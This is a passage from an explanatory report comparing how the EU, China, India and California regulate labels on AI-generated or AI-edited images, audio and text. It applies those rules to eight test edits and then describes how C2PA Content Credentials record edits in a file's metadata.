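Google and Meta announced in late July 2026 that they were signing the Code, and both complained about labels in their announcements. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that many overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. She added that more regulation while the technology was still developing could undermine the EU's own goals of competitiveness and simplification. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that a growing array of labels would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

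However, the duty to add a visible label falls mostly on whoever uses the AI tool. The European Commission's examples of companies that signed the Code's section for deployers include Getty Images, Lufthansa and Bulgari, but not Google or Meta. An advertiser that makes a picture with Meta's tools has to label it. More than 8 million advertisers used at least one of those tools by the end of March 2026, according to PPC Land. In July, Google added a setting for declaring AI content to five of its advertising products. Reinisch's statement mentions nothing similar at Meta.

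eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* quotes the official case for the rules, from Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. She said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, especially when it can shape public debate. The worry about too many labels is also weaker than it first appears, because Article 50(4) does not cover obvious fantasy, harmless retouching or properly reviewed articles. Deployers can meet their duty with a platform's own labelling tool if the resulting label is clear enough, so a post does not necessarily need two labels.

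Missing labels currently look like a bigger problem than unnecessary ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on politically and socially sensitive subjects or with AI-related keywords, and experts examined 500 of them. Only 33 per cent of the deep fakes they identified on sensitive subjects had a platform label, and these deep fakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts also counted convincing fakes made without AI, which the AI Act does not cover, so the figure does not measure how many people broke Article 50(4). The study partly supports the two companies, since label designs and rules differed considerably between platforms, but a shared icon, which the Code offers, is a more obvious remedy than fewer labels.

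### The test edits that come out differently

Whether a publisher needs to label a photo after removing a passer-by (edit 2) depends on the context. The photo probably needs no label in a travel brochure, but it does in a news report on a curfew. The Act does not apply to the owner of a family album who makes the same edit.

Slimming a body (edit 3) always needs a mark, but it needs a label only if it would mislead the likely audience. A fashion brand could argue that narrowing a model's waist is one of the "cosmetic adjustments" in point 116. That argument is weak if the picture advertises trousers, because buyers want to see how the trousers fit, and hopeless if it advertises a diet plan.

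Conversely, the sharpened face (edit 4) can need a label without needing a mark. The marking rule, read literally, exempts sharpening. But if a newspaper prints a suspect's face with features that a model invented, readers will think the camera recorded those features on a real person, so the newspaper would have to label the picture.

Noise reduction (edit 5) needs no label if it doesn't change the speaker's words or way of speaking. This seems to hold even for tools that synthesise the speech again, which don't fit neatly under the marking rule. But if an interview at a street protest is cleaned until it sounds like it was recorded in a quiet office, it might mislead listeners about where it took place.

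A cloned word (edit 6) requires a mark, and usually a label too, because listeners will believe that the speaker said it. The case is less clear when a podcast uses a clone of its host's voice to correct a misread date. The host never spoke the new date, but the corrected sentence is true, and the publisher could argue that the change is insignificant.

A rewritten article (edit 8) may need a mark but no label, depending on its subject and who checked it. If the article concerns a matter of public interest and an editor properly reviews the new version, the newspaper can publish it without a label. The software's watermark may still be in the text, so anyone who pasted the article into the provider's detection tool could find that AI had worked on it.

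## China's labelling rules

Chinese law has no exception for standard editing. Since January 2023, companies that run AI editing services have had to put a hidden mark in whatever their users produce or edit, even if a user only removes a speck of dust. Only some of these services must also add a visible notice. But since September 2025, a social media platform that finds the hidden mark in an uploaded file has had to tell the public that AI generated the content. A photograph with one speck removed can therefore get the same notice as a picture generated from a prompt.

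Chinese regulators use the word "label" for two kinds of sign. Explicit labels are signs that users can see or hear. Implicit labels are stored in the file's data and correspond to the EU's marks.

### Three layers of rules

The oldest layer is a set of provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for making or editing text, sound, pictures, video or virtual scenes with generative algorithms. They took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a translation in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text. Article 16 requires providers to attach signs that do not get in users' way to all content that people produce or edit with the service, and to keep logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label as well if the service "might cause confusion or mislead the public" and belongs to one of five categories:

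1. chatbots, writing assistants and other services that imitate a human in generating or editing text;
2. services that synthesise or imitate voices, and voice editors that significantly change the characteristics that identify a person;
3. services that generate pictures or video of people, for instance by creating, swapping or manipulating faces or by manipulating posture, and editors that significantly change the characteristics that identify a person;
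4. services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes;
5. other services whose functions "generate or significantly alter information content".

Providers of any other deep synthesis service only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. The word "significantly" gives picture and voice editors some room for small changes, although the provisions do not define how much. The entry on text has no such qualifier, so it covers chatbots that make even minor edits, such as correcting a comma.

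It is also unclear whether the condition about confusing the public applies to each picture or to the service as a whole. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the research group Oxford China Policy Lab, treats it as a condition on the content and adds that the rules do not clearly define confusion. An appendix to the national labelling standard supports the other reading, because it describes the listed services themselves as ones that may confuse people. The appendix also adds text-to-image, music and video generators to the list.

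The second layer is the labelling Measures, which four government bodies issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September that year. In AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 4 refers back to Article 17 of the older provisions and Article 5 to Article 16, and both add detail on where the labels go. The Measures also give duties to platforms, and anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Private individuals are not exempt, whereas the EU's labelling duty does not cover purely personal use.

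The Measures define AI content as information that AI has "generated or synthesized", without the word "edited" that appears throughout the 2022 provisions. OCPL treats the Measures as implementing rules that leave the older provisions in force, so the makers of editing tools presumably still have to label edited content. It is less clear whether users must declare it. Someone who posts a holiday photograph after using an AI tool to remove a stranger could reasonably think it is still a photograph and needs no declaration.

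The third layer, the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the Measures and specifies the wording, size and data format of the labels.

### What the labels look like

*China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the standard. An explicit label on text can be a phrase such as "AI-generated" or a superscript "AI", placed at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. On a picture, the label must be at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5 per cent as tall as the picture's shortest side, so a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels needs characters at least 100 pixels high. The same size rule applies to video, where the label must appear on the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds.

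For audio, the provider can use either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The rhythm is meant for clips too short for a spoken notice, but listeners who don't know Morse code may not recognize it as a label.

Except for the superscript and the Morse rhythm, every explicit label must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthesised". The standard offers no wording for a human-made work that AI has changed, whereas the EU has a voluntary "MODIFIED" icon. If a retouched photograph needs a label, the label must describe it as generated or synthesised.

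The implicit label is a metadata field called "AIGC". It records how certain it is that AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a number for the item. Two reserved fields can optionally store security information, for instance to show whether anyone has altered the label. Watermarks and hidden marking inside text are also optional. In the official answers that accompanied the Measures, the regulators explain that these techniques are still difficult or could raise companies' costs (reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*). The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, asks its signatories for both signed metadata and a watermark on most files.

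A chatbot can show its explicit label on the screen around the conversation, but if users can download, copy or export the content, the file must contain its own explicit label. Under Article 9 of the Measures, the provider may supply a file without the explicit label if the user asks for one and an agreement sets out the user's labelling duties. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, and the user must declare the AI content and add an explicit label before publishing it.

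This option presumably exists for people such as designers, who don't want a notice in the corner of a draft. Some companies charge for it. According to OCPL, Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, puts the visible label on free users' files but not on paying users' files. Another ByteDance service, for short AI dramas, explains the legal requirements to users before giving them the unlabelled version.

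### What a platform does with an upload

Article 6 of the Measures sets out the checks for platforms that distribute content. A platform begins with the file's metadata. If it finds no implicit label there, it relies on the uploader's declaration, and if the uploader has declared nothing, on any other signs of AI that it detects. The wording of the notice depends on the result:

| What the platform finds | What the notice must tell the public | Value in the metadata |
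|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares AI | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then adds its name or code to the metadata, along with its own number for the item. It must also offer uploaders a labelling function and remind them to use it.

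The grades reflect how strong the platform's evidence is, which sometimes produces odd results. If an uploader declares that a model made the whole picture, the platform marks it as "may be" AI-generated, because it has only the uploader's word. A picture that has lost its metadata but still has a visible "AI-generated" label in the corner is graded "suspected". None of the three notices specifies what AI changed or how much. Mistakes can also spread, because a platform that wrongly suspects a hand-drawn illustration has to record that suspicion in the file.

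Sources disagree on whether platforms must look for traces of AI. OCPL states that they must actively detect AI content, and Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* tells customers that online services "must detect and label" it. Alibaba Cloud sells a detection service, so it has an interest in this stricter reading. Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, rejected it in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu wrote that the system does not make detection compulsory, given what platforms can technically recognise, and instead combines, at low cost, users' declarations with traces that platforms happen to identify. The same concern for cost explains why the implicit label records only the most recent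 platform, not the whole chain of reposts.

The text of Article 6 supports Yu, since it requires a notice only when the platform detects something. In practice, a large platform would take a risk by not looking, because regulators run regular campaigns against unlabelled content and a platform full of it would be an obvious target. But no standard sets how much of it a platform must catch, and OCPL calls the non-binding official guidance on detection vague.

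### Enforcement and wrong labels

Yu reported that in the first four months the main AI services, including the chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, labelled more than 150 billion items, and that platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. The first figure includes text from chatbots, most of which people presumably never post, so the gap between the two figures does not measure missing notices. Yu also cited a survey from one month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4 per cent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 per cent thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The secretariat of the technical committee that issued guidance for the system ran the survey, which measured opinions and did not test whether the labels were correct.

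The CAC mainly supervises AI services, app stores and platforms, while the police pursue people who use AI to spread false news. In March 2025, before the Measures applied, police detained a user for eight days for publishing an AI-written rumour that a celebrity had lost a fortune gambling. One CAC campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, including prohibited content other than unlabelled AI material. OCPL compares this with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day.

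Platforms also have reasons besides the law to act against unlabelled AI posts. Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as Rednote, announced in February 2026 that it would limit the reach of AI posts that users had not labelled. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that realistic videos made with a new ByteDance model had caused an outcry, partly because some impersonated public figures. According to OCPL, Xiaohongshu dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April, but more than 800,000 were accounts run by AI and only about 150,000 were fake AI posts. In early June, OCPL's researcher still found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu and WeChat.

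One cause is that the implicit label, like other metadata, may be lost when someone takes a screenshot or changes the file format. The Measures forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so, but such tools are sold on the shopping site Taobao. The overseas version of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model adds no visible label by default, and people in China can access it through a VPN. When a file has no metadata or declaration, platforms rely on detectors and human reviewers, and detectors do much worse when AI has changed only part of a genuine picture.

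Wrong labels are a common complaint too. OCPL describes writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo whom the platforms accused of using AI after they followed popular post templates. Some digital artists now draw on livestreams to prove that they made their work themselves.

A user surnamed Tang sued a platform in the Beijing Internet Court after it decided that a text Tang posted contained unlabelled AI content, hid the text and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI. The platform replied that software had flagged the text and a human reviewer had confirmed the finding, and that it did not have to explain how the software worked because this was a technical secret. The court's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), a summary of the case from November, reports that the platform lost.

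The court accepted that the platform's contract with users allowed it to check for AI content, but only on a reasonable basis. It considered it unrealistic to demand drafts or source files from Tang for text written on the spot. Because the platform controlled the software and its results, it had to produce evidence or an explanation. The court ordered it to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The platform lost because it did not explain its result, so the ruling does not establish whether Tang used AI. The ruling probably helps writers more than artists, because a platform could more reasonably ask artists for sketches or layered files.

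The penalty also went further than Article 6, which in such a case requires only a notice that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. Such a notice still damages an artist's reputation, but readers can see the work and judge for themselves.

### The eight test edits under Chinese rules

Regulators published answers to ten questions with the Measures, but none covers beauty filters, retouching, noise reduction or AI polishing of text, and the standard sets no minimum amount of change. The best guide is Article 23 of the deep synthesis provisions, which lists examples of the technology. They include converting the style of a text, editing voice attributes, background sound or a person's attributes, and enhancing images. AGORA translates another example as "restoration", but the term in the Chinese original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), is *tuxiang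 xiufu*, which can also mean inpainting, or generative fill.

Removing a dust spot with an online generative-fill service (edit 1) therefore seems to require an implicit label. It is less clear whether the photograph also needs an explicit label. It does if Article 17 applies to the service as a whole, because the tool can significantly alter a picture, but not if the test is whether this particular picture could confuse people. The answer matters little once the photographer uploads the file to a social network, because the platform will find the implicit label and must tell the public that the content is AI-generated. Instagram treated PetaPixel's photograph of the Galata Tower the same way. A photographer who removes the same spot with the Clone Stamp does not have to declare anything.

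Removing a passer-by (edit 2) leads to the same notice as removing the dust spot, but the case for an explicit label is stronger because the scene has changed. Again, the notice does not depend on whether the picture illustrates a travel story or a report on a curfew.

Slimming a face or body (edit 3) counts as editing a person's attributes, so it needs an implicit label. It needs an explicit label, under the entry on pictures of people, only if it significantly changes the characteristics that identify the person. A slightly narrower waist probably doesn't, but a beauty filter that reshapes the eyes, nose and jaw might. The provisions set no threshold between the two. Unlike the EU's marking and labelling rules, they require services that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to tell the person concerned and get their consent. The provisions apply only to internet information services,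 so a beauty filter that runs entirely on a phone may not be covered.

The sharpened face (edit 4) needs an implicit label because Article 23 lists image enhancement. Read literally, the EU's exemption for sharpening would let the same picture go unmarked. The Chinese entry on changing identifying characteristics fits poorly because a blurred face has few to change, but inventing a face seems to alter the content significantly.

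Article 23 does not mention noise reduction (edit 5), and nothing official settles how the rules apply to it. It could count as editing a voice or background sound, but a simple filter that turns down a hum is not a generative algorithm. If the software resynthesises the speech, the result falls under the entry on synthetic voices, and the provider may have to add an explicit label even if the words are unchanged.

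A cloned word (edit 6) is a clearer case, because Article 17 lists voice imitation. The audio needs both labels. The explicit one can come at the end, so someone listening to an hour-long interview may hear four beeps after the last answer and be unable to tell which word AI supplied.

Read literally, Article 17 requires an explicit label on text whose grammar a chatbot has corrected (edit 7), because it covers services that imitate a human in editing text and sets no minimum amount of editing. A conventional spellchecker could make the same corrections without a label because it doesn't imitate a human. A superscript "AI" is enough, but the chatbot's text needs it whether the chatbot corrected three verbs or wrote the whole piece.

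The rewritten article (edit 8) also needs an explicit label. Unlike the EU's rule for published text, the Measures have no exception for text that an editor has checked and taken responsibility for. Other Chinese rules take precedence where they set separate labelling requirements for activities such as news publishing. Where no such rules apply, an editor who has checked the article still has to declare it when posting it on a platform, and the platform will add a notice that it may be AI-generated.

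## Laws that list the permitted edits in India and California

India and California list harmless edits in the law itself, whereas the European Commission's list is only guidance and Chinese regulators have not published one. India's rules, in force since February 2026, cover realistic sound and pictures on almost any subject but exclude some routine edits, such as colour correction. A Californian law in force since January 2026 covers only the images that agents use to sell property.

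### India's definition and its exclusion

On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the 2021 rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. The amendments took effect ten days later. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government portal, they define "synthetically generated information" as sound or pictures created or altered "using a computer resource" so that they appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for the real thing.

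The definition does not mention AI, so it makes no difference whether an editor removes a passer-by with generative fill or the Clone Stamp. It covers only individuals and events, so a doctored photograph of an empty flat would probably fall outside it. The EU's definition of a deep fake also includes objects and places.

According to the law firm JSA (2026), the exclusion covers "routine or good-faith" editing, formatting, enhancement, colour correction, noise reduction, transcription and compression. It applies only if the edit "does not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning" of the original. Other exclusions cover accessibility improvements and certain educational or conceptual uses.

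In practice the condition matters far more than the list. An editor who darkens a suspect's skin could not rely on colour correction being listed, and an ordinary crop is surely routine editing even though cropping is not listed. If the ministry deleted every named technique except "editing", most cases would be decided the same way. The list mainly reassures people who use common tools, as do the ministry's published answers to questions. ThePrint quotes one of them: "Not every AI-assisted creation or editing qualifies as SGI" (the ministry's abbreviation for synthetically generated information).

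The editor's motive doesn't matter under most labelling rules, but the words "good-faith" make it relevant here. That wording helps an honest editor very little, because good-faith edits must still meet the condition about meaning.

Mondaq's legal commentary *Decoding the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment* objects that a test based on perception is subjective, and that companies selling marketing or video-editing tools may have to be ready to defend a claim to the exemption. The EU's test for deep fakes has the same weakness, but the Commission, unlike the Indian definition, specifies whose beliefs count.

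### What users declare and platforms check

Large social media platforms must ask users whether content is synthetically generated before publishing it. They must also check the answer with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures". If the answer or the check confirms that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it clearly and prominently. Services that people use to create such content must also label it and attach metadata or an identifier.

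Someone who has removed a stranger from a wedding video has to make a difficult legal judgement about whether the removal materially alters the "context".

India's rules require platforms to verify content by technical means, whereas a senior official in China has denied that platforms there must run detectors. The platform's check is harder still because software can look for a watermark or for statistical traces of AI, and neither corresponds to the legal definition. A genuine interview may contain traces of AI because someone used it to remove traffic noise, which the rules permit. A crowd pasted in by hand may contain none, although the rules cover it. A platform that relies on a detector will therefore label some recordings that the law excludes and miss some fakes that the law covers.

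Platforms also have a reason to label too much, because an unnecessary label carries no risk comparable to that of breaking the rules. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that a company that breaks them may lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post.

The ministry's draft of October 2025 required the label to cover at least 10 per cent of the visual area. On a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, that would have been a band 200 pixels deep across the whole width. The final rules require only that the label be prominent, which Singh describes as allowing for technical and creative differences. A fixed size would have been easier to enforce because software can measure it, but it would have spoiled many pictures that had only small edits.

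Critics have focused at least as much on the new removal deadlines. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful material after a court order or a reasoned government notice, and two hours after a complaint about nudity or impersonation. Free-speech advocates fear that platforms will delete lawful satire because they lack time to review it. These deadlines apply to unlawful content, so a missing label alone does not trigger the three-hour limit. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the labelling and removal duties were in place, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). No published decision seems to have settled where routine editing ends.

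### The test edits in India

The two text edits, correcting grammar (edit 7) and rewriting an article (edit 8), are outside the rules. Mondaq's *AI and Accountability* points out that the October draft could have covered AI-written text. The final definition covers only sound and pictures. JSA mentions a possible exception for text that amounts to a false document or false electronic record.

Removing a dust spot (edit 1) is routine whatever the tool. Removing a passer-by (edit 2) again depends on where the picture appears. Under the Indian rules the uploader is asked about this, which is sensible because the uploader usually knows. Slimming a body (edit 3) is less clear, because it is a kind of enhancement but also shows a real person with a body they do not have. The rules set no threshold between a flattering portrait and a fraudulent diet advertisement.

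The condition is most useful for the sharpened face (edit 4). Enhancement is on the list of permitted edits, but if a model has invented a suspect's features, the picture misrepresents who was there and needs a label.

The rules exempt noise reduction (edit 5) by name, though a clean-up that disguises where the recording took place could lose the exemption because of the word "context". Replacing a word with a voice clone (edit 6) needs a label if it changes the meaning of the recording. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* lists voice cloning among the techniques the rules cover.

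### California's rule for property photographs

California's AB 723 became law on 10 October 2025. It applies to real estate brokers and salespeople, and anyone acting for them, when they advertise property for sale. AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025) reproduces the text, which contains two lists.

Under one law, an image is "digitally altered" if someone has used editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements such as furniture, appliances, floors, walls, paint or landscaping. The definition also covers things beyond the property, including streetlights, utility poles, neighbouring buildings and the view from a window.

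The other list contains the changes that do not count: exposure, lighting, white balance, colour correction, sharpening, angle, straightening, cropping and other common adjustments "that do not change the representation of the real property". An image is exempt only if it has had no other kind of edit.

In July 2025, an earlier version of the bill covered only changes to the property itself and exempted adjustments that left its "condition" alone, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 723* (2025). The California Association of Realtors wanted to limit the bill to material changes, so that agents would not be liable for trivial edits. The Senate instead extended it to cover paint colour, utility poles, window views and neighbouring properties, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Erasing a utility pole across the street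 from a photo does not change the condition of the house, but it gives buyers a different idea of what it is like to live there.

The test is therefore whether the representation has changed, so nobody has to prove that a buyer was misled. An agent who adds a digital sofa to a photo of an empty living room must disclose it, even if every buyer would guess that it was added. The agent does not have to disclose renting a real sofa for the photo.

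The final wording is ambiguous about whether the condition on representation applies to every adjustment on the list or only to the "other common" ones at the end. CRMLS's *Digitally Altered Images FAQs*, guidance from a Californian service through which agents share listings, applies it to every adjustment. The difference matters for cropping, which can remove a motorway from the edge of the frame. However, no rule about editing can prevent a photographer from getting the same picture by standing with their back to the motorway.

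Sky replacement, in which software swaps a grey sky for a blue one, is a more common problem, and neither list mentions it. The sky is an element in the image, so a literal reading requires a notice. Inman's *What you should know about California's new listing photo law* (2026) proposes the simpler test of whether the edit makes the property look different from how it is. A blue sky over a suburban house arguably does not, but the same sky in the window of a flat sold for its view might.

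Only three of the test edits are relevant to these photographs. Removing a spot caused by dust on the lens (edit 1) needs no notice, even with generative fill, but removing a damp spot of the same size from the bedroom wall does. Removing a passer-by (edit 2) probably changes nothing about the property, though removing the nightly queue outside the club next door would. Sharpening is on the exempt list, but a generative sharpener (the tool in edit 4) can turn a blurred laminate worktop into veined marble, which needs a notice on CRMLS's reading. The law does not cover written descriptions, so an agent can have a chatbot rewrite one (edit 8) without disclosing it, but remains responsible for any false claim in it.

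### The original as an alternative to a label

The notice must be on or next to the altered image, with a link or QR code to the original. On a website the agent controls, the listing itself must include the original or a link to it.

Publishing the original alongside the edited picture lets a buyer see what changed and decide whether it matters. A buyer who sees only the words "digitally altered" has to guess whether they refer to a new armchair or a missing crack in the ceiling. Disclosing a trivial edit does the agent little harm, because buyers can see that it is trivial. When a photographer's speck removal triggered Instagram's "Made with AI" label, the label did not show viewers how minor the edit was.

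The law allows a listing to link to the original picture instead of showing it, and some buyers won't open the link. CRMLS is stricter and requires the original and edited pictures side by side in the listing. It also bans some edits even with a notice, including changes to wall colour and flooring, and landscaping that the seller will not carry out. CRMLS sends a warning for a first violation and imposes a $250 fine if the agent does not correct the listing in time.

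Publishing the original would be a hard remedy to copy outside property sales. It would reveal the faces of witnesses that had been blurred, and it would humiliate many people who had used a beauty filter. Even in property sales it reduces sellers' privacy, because agents use software to remove personal belongings from photos and the original shows them all.

### Objections and enforcement

The realtors' association argued that the law was unnecessary because California already prohibited false advertising of property. It also objected that agents cannot control what happens to their pictures on other websites that copy the listings. The Assembly still passed the bill by 66 votes to 2.

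*Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (California Department of Real Estate, 2026) warns agents that failing to review AI-made images may lead to a violation even if the alteration was unintentional. A wilful violation is a crime, but in *AB 2025* (2026), a June analysis, the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development expected few prosecutions and considered complaints to the department more likely. The department was still writing detailed regulations then. No disciplinary case over an undisclosed edit seems to have become public. Inman considers lawsuits the bigger risk for agents, particularly from buyers who never visited the property.

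The only large count of altered photographs comes from Coraly, a company that sells services to estate agents. It examined about 40,000 listing photos from four American property websites in the first quarter of 2026. *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* (Delozier, 2026) reports that 10.8 per cent showed signs of digital alteration and that more than 90 per cent of those had no visible disclosure. The sample covers the whole country, so it does not measure how many Californian agents broke the law. The count probably also misses the most skilful edits, because they leave few signs.

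### Why the narrow law can be more exact

California's lawmakers knew that home buyers would look at the pictures and how an altered one could hurt them. A buyer might waste a day on a visit, or make an offer on a house with a worse view than the photograph showed. The lawmakers could therefore list the things that matter to buyers, such as walls and utility poles. An agent can check most edits against that list without a theory of what a picture means. The publisher is also a licensed professional, who could lose that licence.

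India's ministry listed permitted techniques because its rules had to cover every user and every subject, and no list of important objects could cover both a wedding video and a riot. The same technique can be harmless in one picture and deceptive in another, so the rules also need a general condition about how an edit affects meaning, and somebody has to apply it to each upload.

A new California law extends the state's approach to rentals from 1 January 2027. It applies to anyone who advertises a rental, including private landlords, and repeats the list of exempt adjustments (CalMatters, *AB 2025*, 2026). Landlords' main complaint is about the original photographs, which owners rarely keep, according to Bisnow's *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (2026). Kevin Donnelly, an industry representative, estimated that thousands of apartment communities would need new photographs and had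 heard of costs of thousands of dollars per property. Much of that is a one-off expense, because owners can save the originals from now on.

The rental law also covers images generated entirely by AI, which AB 723 does not clearly do. Such an image has no original, so the landlord only has to disclose that it "has been altered". A landlord who digitally repaints one wall in a photograph must also show tenants the original photograph, while one who generates a whole kitchen from a prompt only has to add the notice. The ordinary rules against false advertising still apply to both.

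## Content Credentials, which record edits without judging them

California's property law gives home buyers access to the original photograph, so they can judge an edit for themselves. Content Credentials apply a similar idea to pictures, recordings, documents and other files. They are signed records of how people and software made and changed a file. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing the format in 2021. Their coalition, C2PA, had more than 500 members by mid-2026, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for signed metadata of this kind.

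The format has no threshold below which an edit is too small to matter. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, quotes a guiding principle that the coalition's standards "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" on the data in a record. Software that checks a record should establish only that its statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with. The maker of a photo editor therefore doesn't have to decide whether removing a passer-by is deceptive. That judgement falls to whoever reads the record, often a platform that turns it into a label.

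### How a record is built

When somebody takes a photograph on a phone that supports the standard, the camera app writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model. They can include a thumbnail of the picture. One assertion must contain a hash of the file, which ties the record to that photograph. The app lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the app embeds in the file. A file can hold several manifests, which together make up its Content Credentials.

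The signature usually identifies the company behind the app or device, not the photographer. That company does not necessarily vouch for everything in the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, explains that a program can include "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as information typed in by a person, and are not attributed to the signer. A validly signed record can therefore contain a false caption.

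When a user opens the photograph in an editor that supports the standard, the editor writes a new manifest that lists the earlier version as an ingredient. If the user pastes in a second picture, the editor lists that as an ingredient too, but records a different relationship to the result. Software can follow these links from the published picture back to the camera. If the earlier manifest still holds its thumbnail, a viewer may be able to see roughly what the photograph looked like before the edit.

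A thumbnail can also reveal something the edit was meant to hide, such as a witness's face. The specification allows people to redact assertions, but the claim must record the redaction. The history may also have a gap at the start, since many files have no manifest when an editor first opens them. Checking software then reports the ingredient's provenance as unknown, not as an error.

### The fields that describe an edit

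Every standard manifest must state whether the file was created or opened for editing, as C2PA explains in its guidance for developers. "Created" covers a new photograph as well as a picture that a model generates from a prompt. Further actions, such as "edited", "enhanced" or "placed", can follow. An action can record the time, the name and version of the software, and a digital source type, a term from a vocabulary that the news standards body IPTC maintains. Five of the terms matter most here:

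| Digital source type | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Content that a model made entirely, without existing media as a main input | A street scene generated from a prompt |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Existing content that generative AI has augmented, corrected or enhanced | A photograph changed with generative fill |
| compositeSynthetic | A mix of elements, at least one of them AI-generated | A collage that includes one generated car |
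| humanEdits | Work by a person | A spot removed by hand |
| computationalCapture | A camera picture that an algorithm helped to produce | A phone photograph merged from several exposures |

Each action can have its own source type, so one file can record both a human photograph and a later AI edit. But if a person retouches an AI-generated portrait by hand, the newest manifest contains an "opened" action and an edit marked humanEdits. The portrait's AI origin appears only in the ingredient, so a program that reads only the newest manifest would miss it.

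The coalition's own advice is not fully consistent about the values. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) gives an example in which an AI program enhances an existing file. The "enhanced" action has the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which the same paper defines as content made entirely by a model. Perhaps the value is meant to describe only the pixels that the program added, but a platform that searches the file for that term would still group an enhanced photograph with pictures generated from prompts. The paper is non-binding guidance, but developers tend to copy examples.

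### Where in the file the edit is

The paper recommends recording which part of a file AI changed, and its main example is a tree removed from the background of a photograph. The user opens a JPEG at 10:00:00 and removes the tree 90 seconds later. The manifest lists two actions. The first, "opened", has a link to the original and its hash. The second, "edited", has the name of the software and the source type compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia.

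The second action also has a "changes" field, which describes a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high. Its origin is at x = 320 and y = 85, which image software normally counts from the top left corner of the picture. Viewing software can draw this rectangle over the picture. A short description records that the user removed unwanted content, a tree.

On a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, the rectangle would cover about 2.7 per cent of the picture, including some of the sky around the tree. A polygon, which the format also allows, could follow the outline more closely. If a program later halves the picture's width and height, the rectangle's starting pixel coordinates should become 160 and 42.5, and a viewer that still used the old ones would highlight the wrong place. C2PA prefers percentages for files that software may resize.

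The same method works for other media. In a video, the record can give both a time range and an area of the frame. The paper's example is a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds, in a rectangle 30 per cent as wide as the frame and 45 per cent as high. In a PDF, the record can point to particular paragraphs. In a sound file, a time range is enough, so a listener could find a single cloned word in an hour-long interview. A Chinese label at the end of the recording would not show where the word was.

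Regions also partly counter the attack that Young and colleagues described, in which a trivial AI edit makes a genuine photograph look fake. Viewers could see, for example, that the edit affected only a corner of the sky. But the regions field is optional, because some editing tools don't work within clearly defined areas, so an attacker could use a tool that leaves it out.

### The model and the prompt

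The July paper also describes an AI disclosure assertion, which a program can attach to an action or an ingredient. The assertion must give the type of model, and can also give the model's name and identifier, a scientific field and the level of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". These details could help a researcher or regulator trace a faulty model, but they are less useful for judging an edit, because the same model can remove a speck or replace a face.

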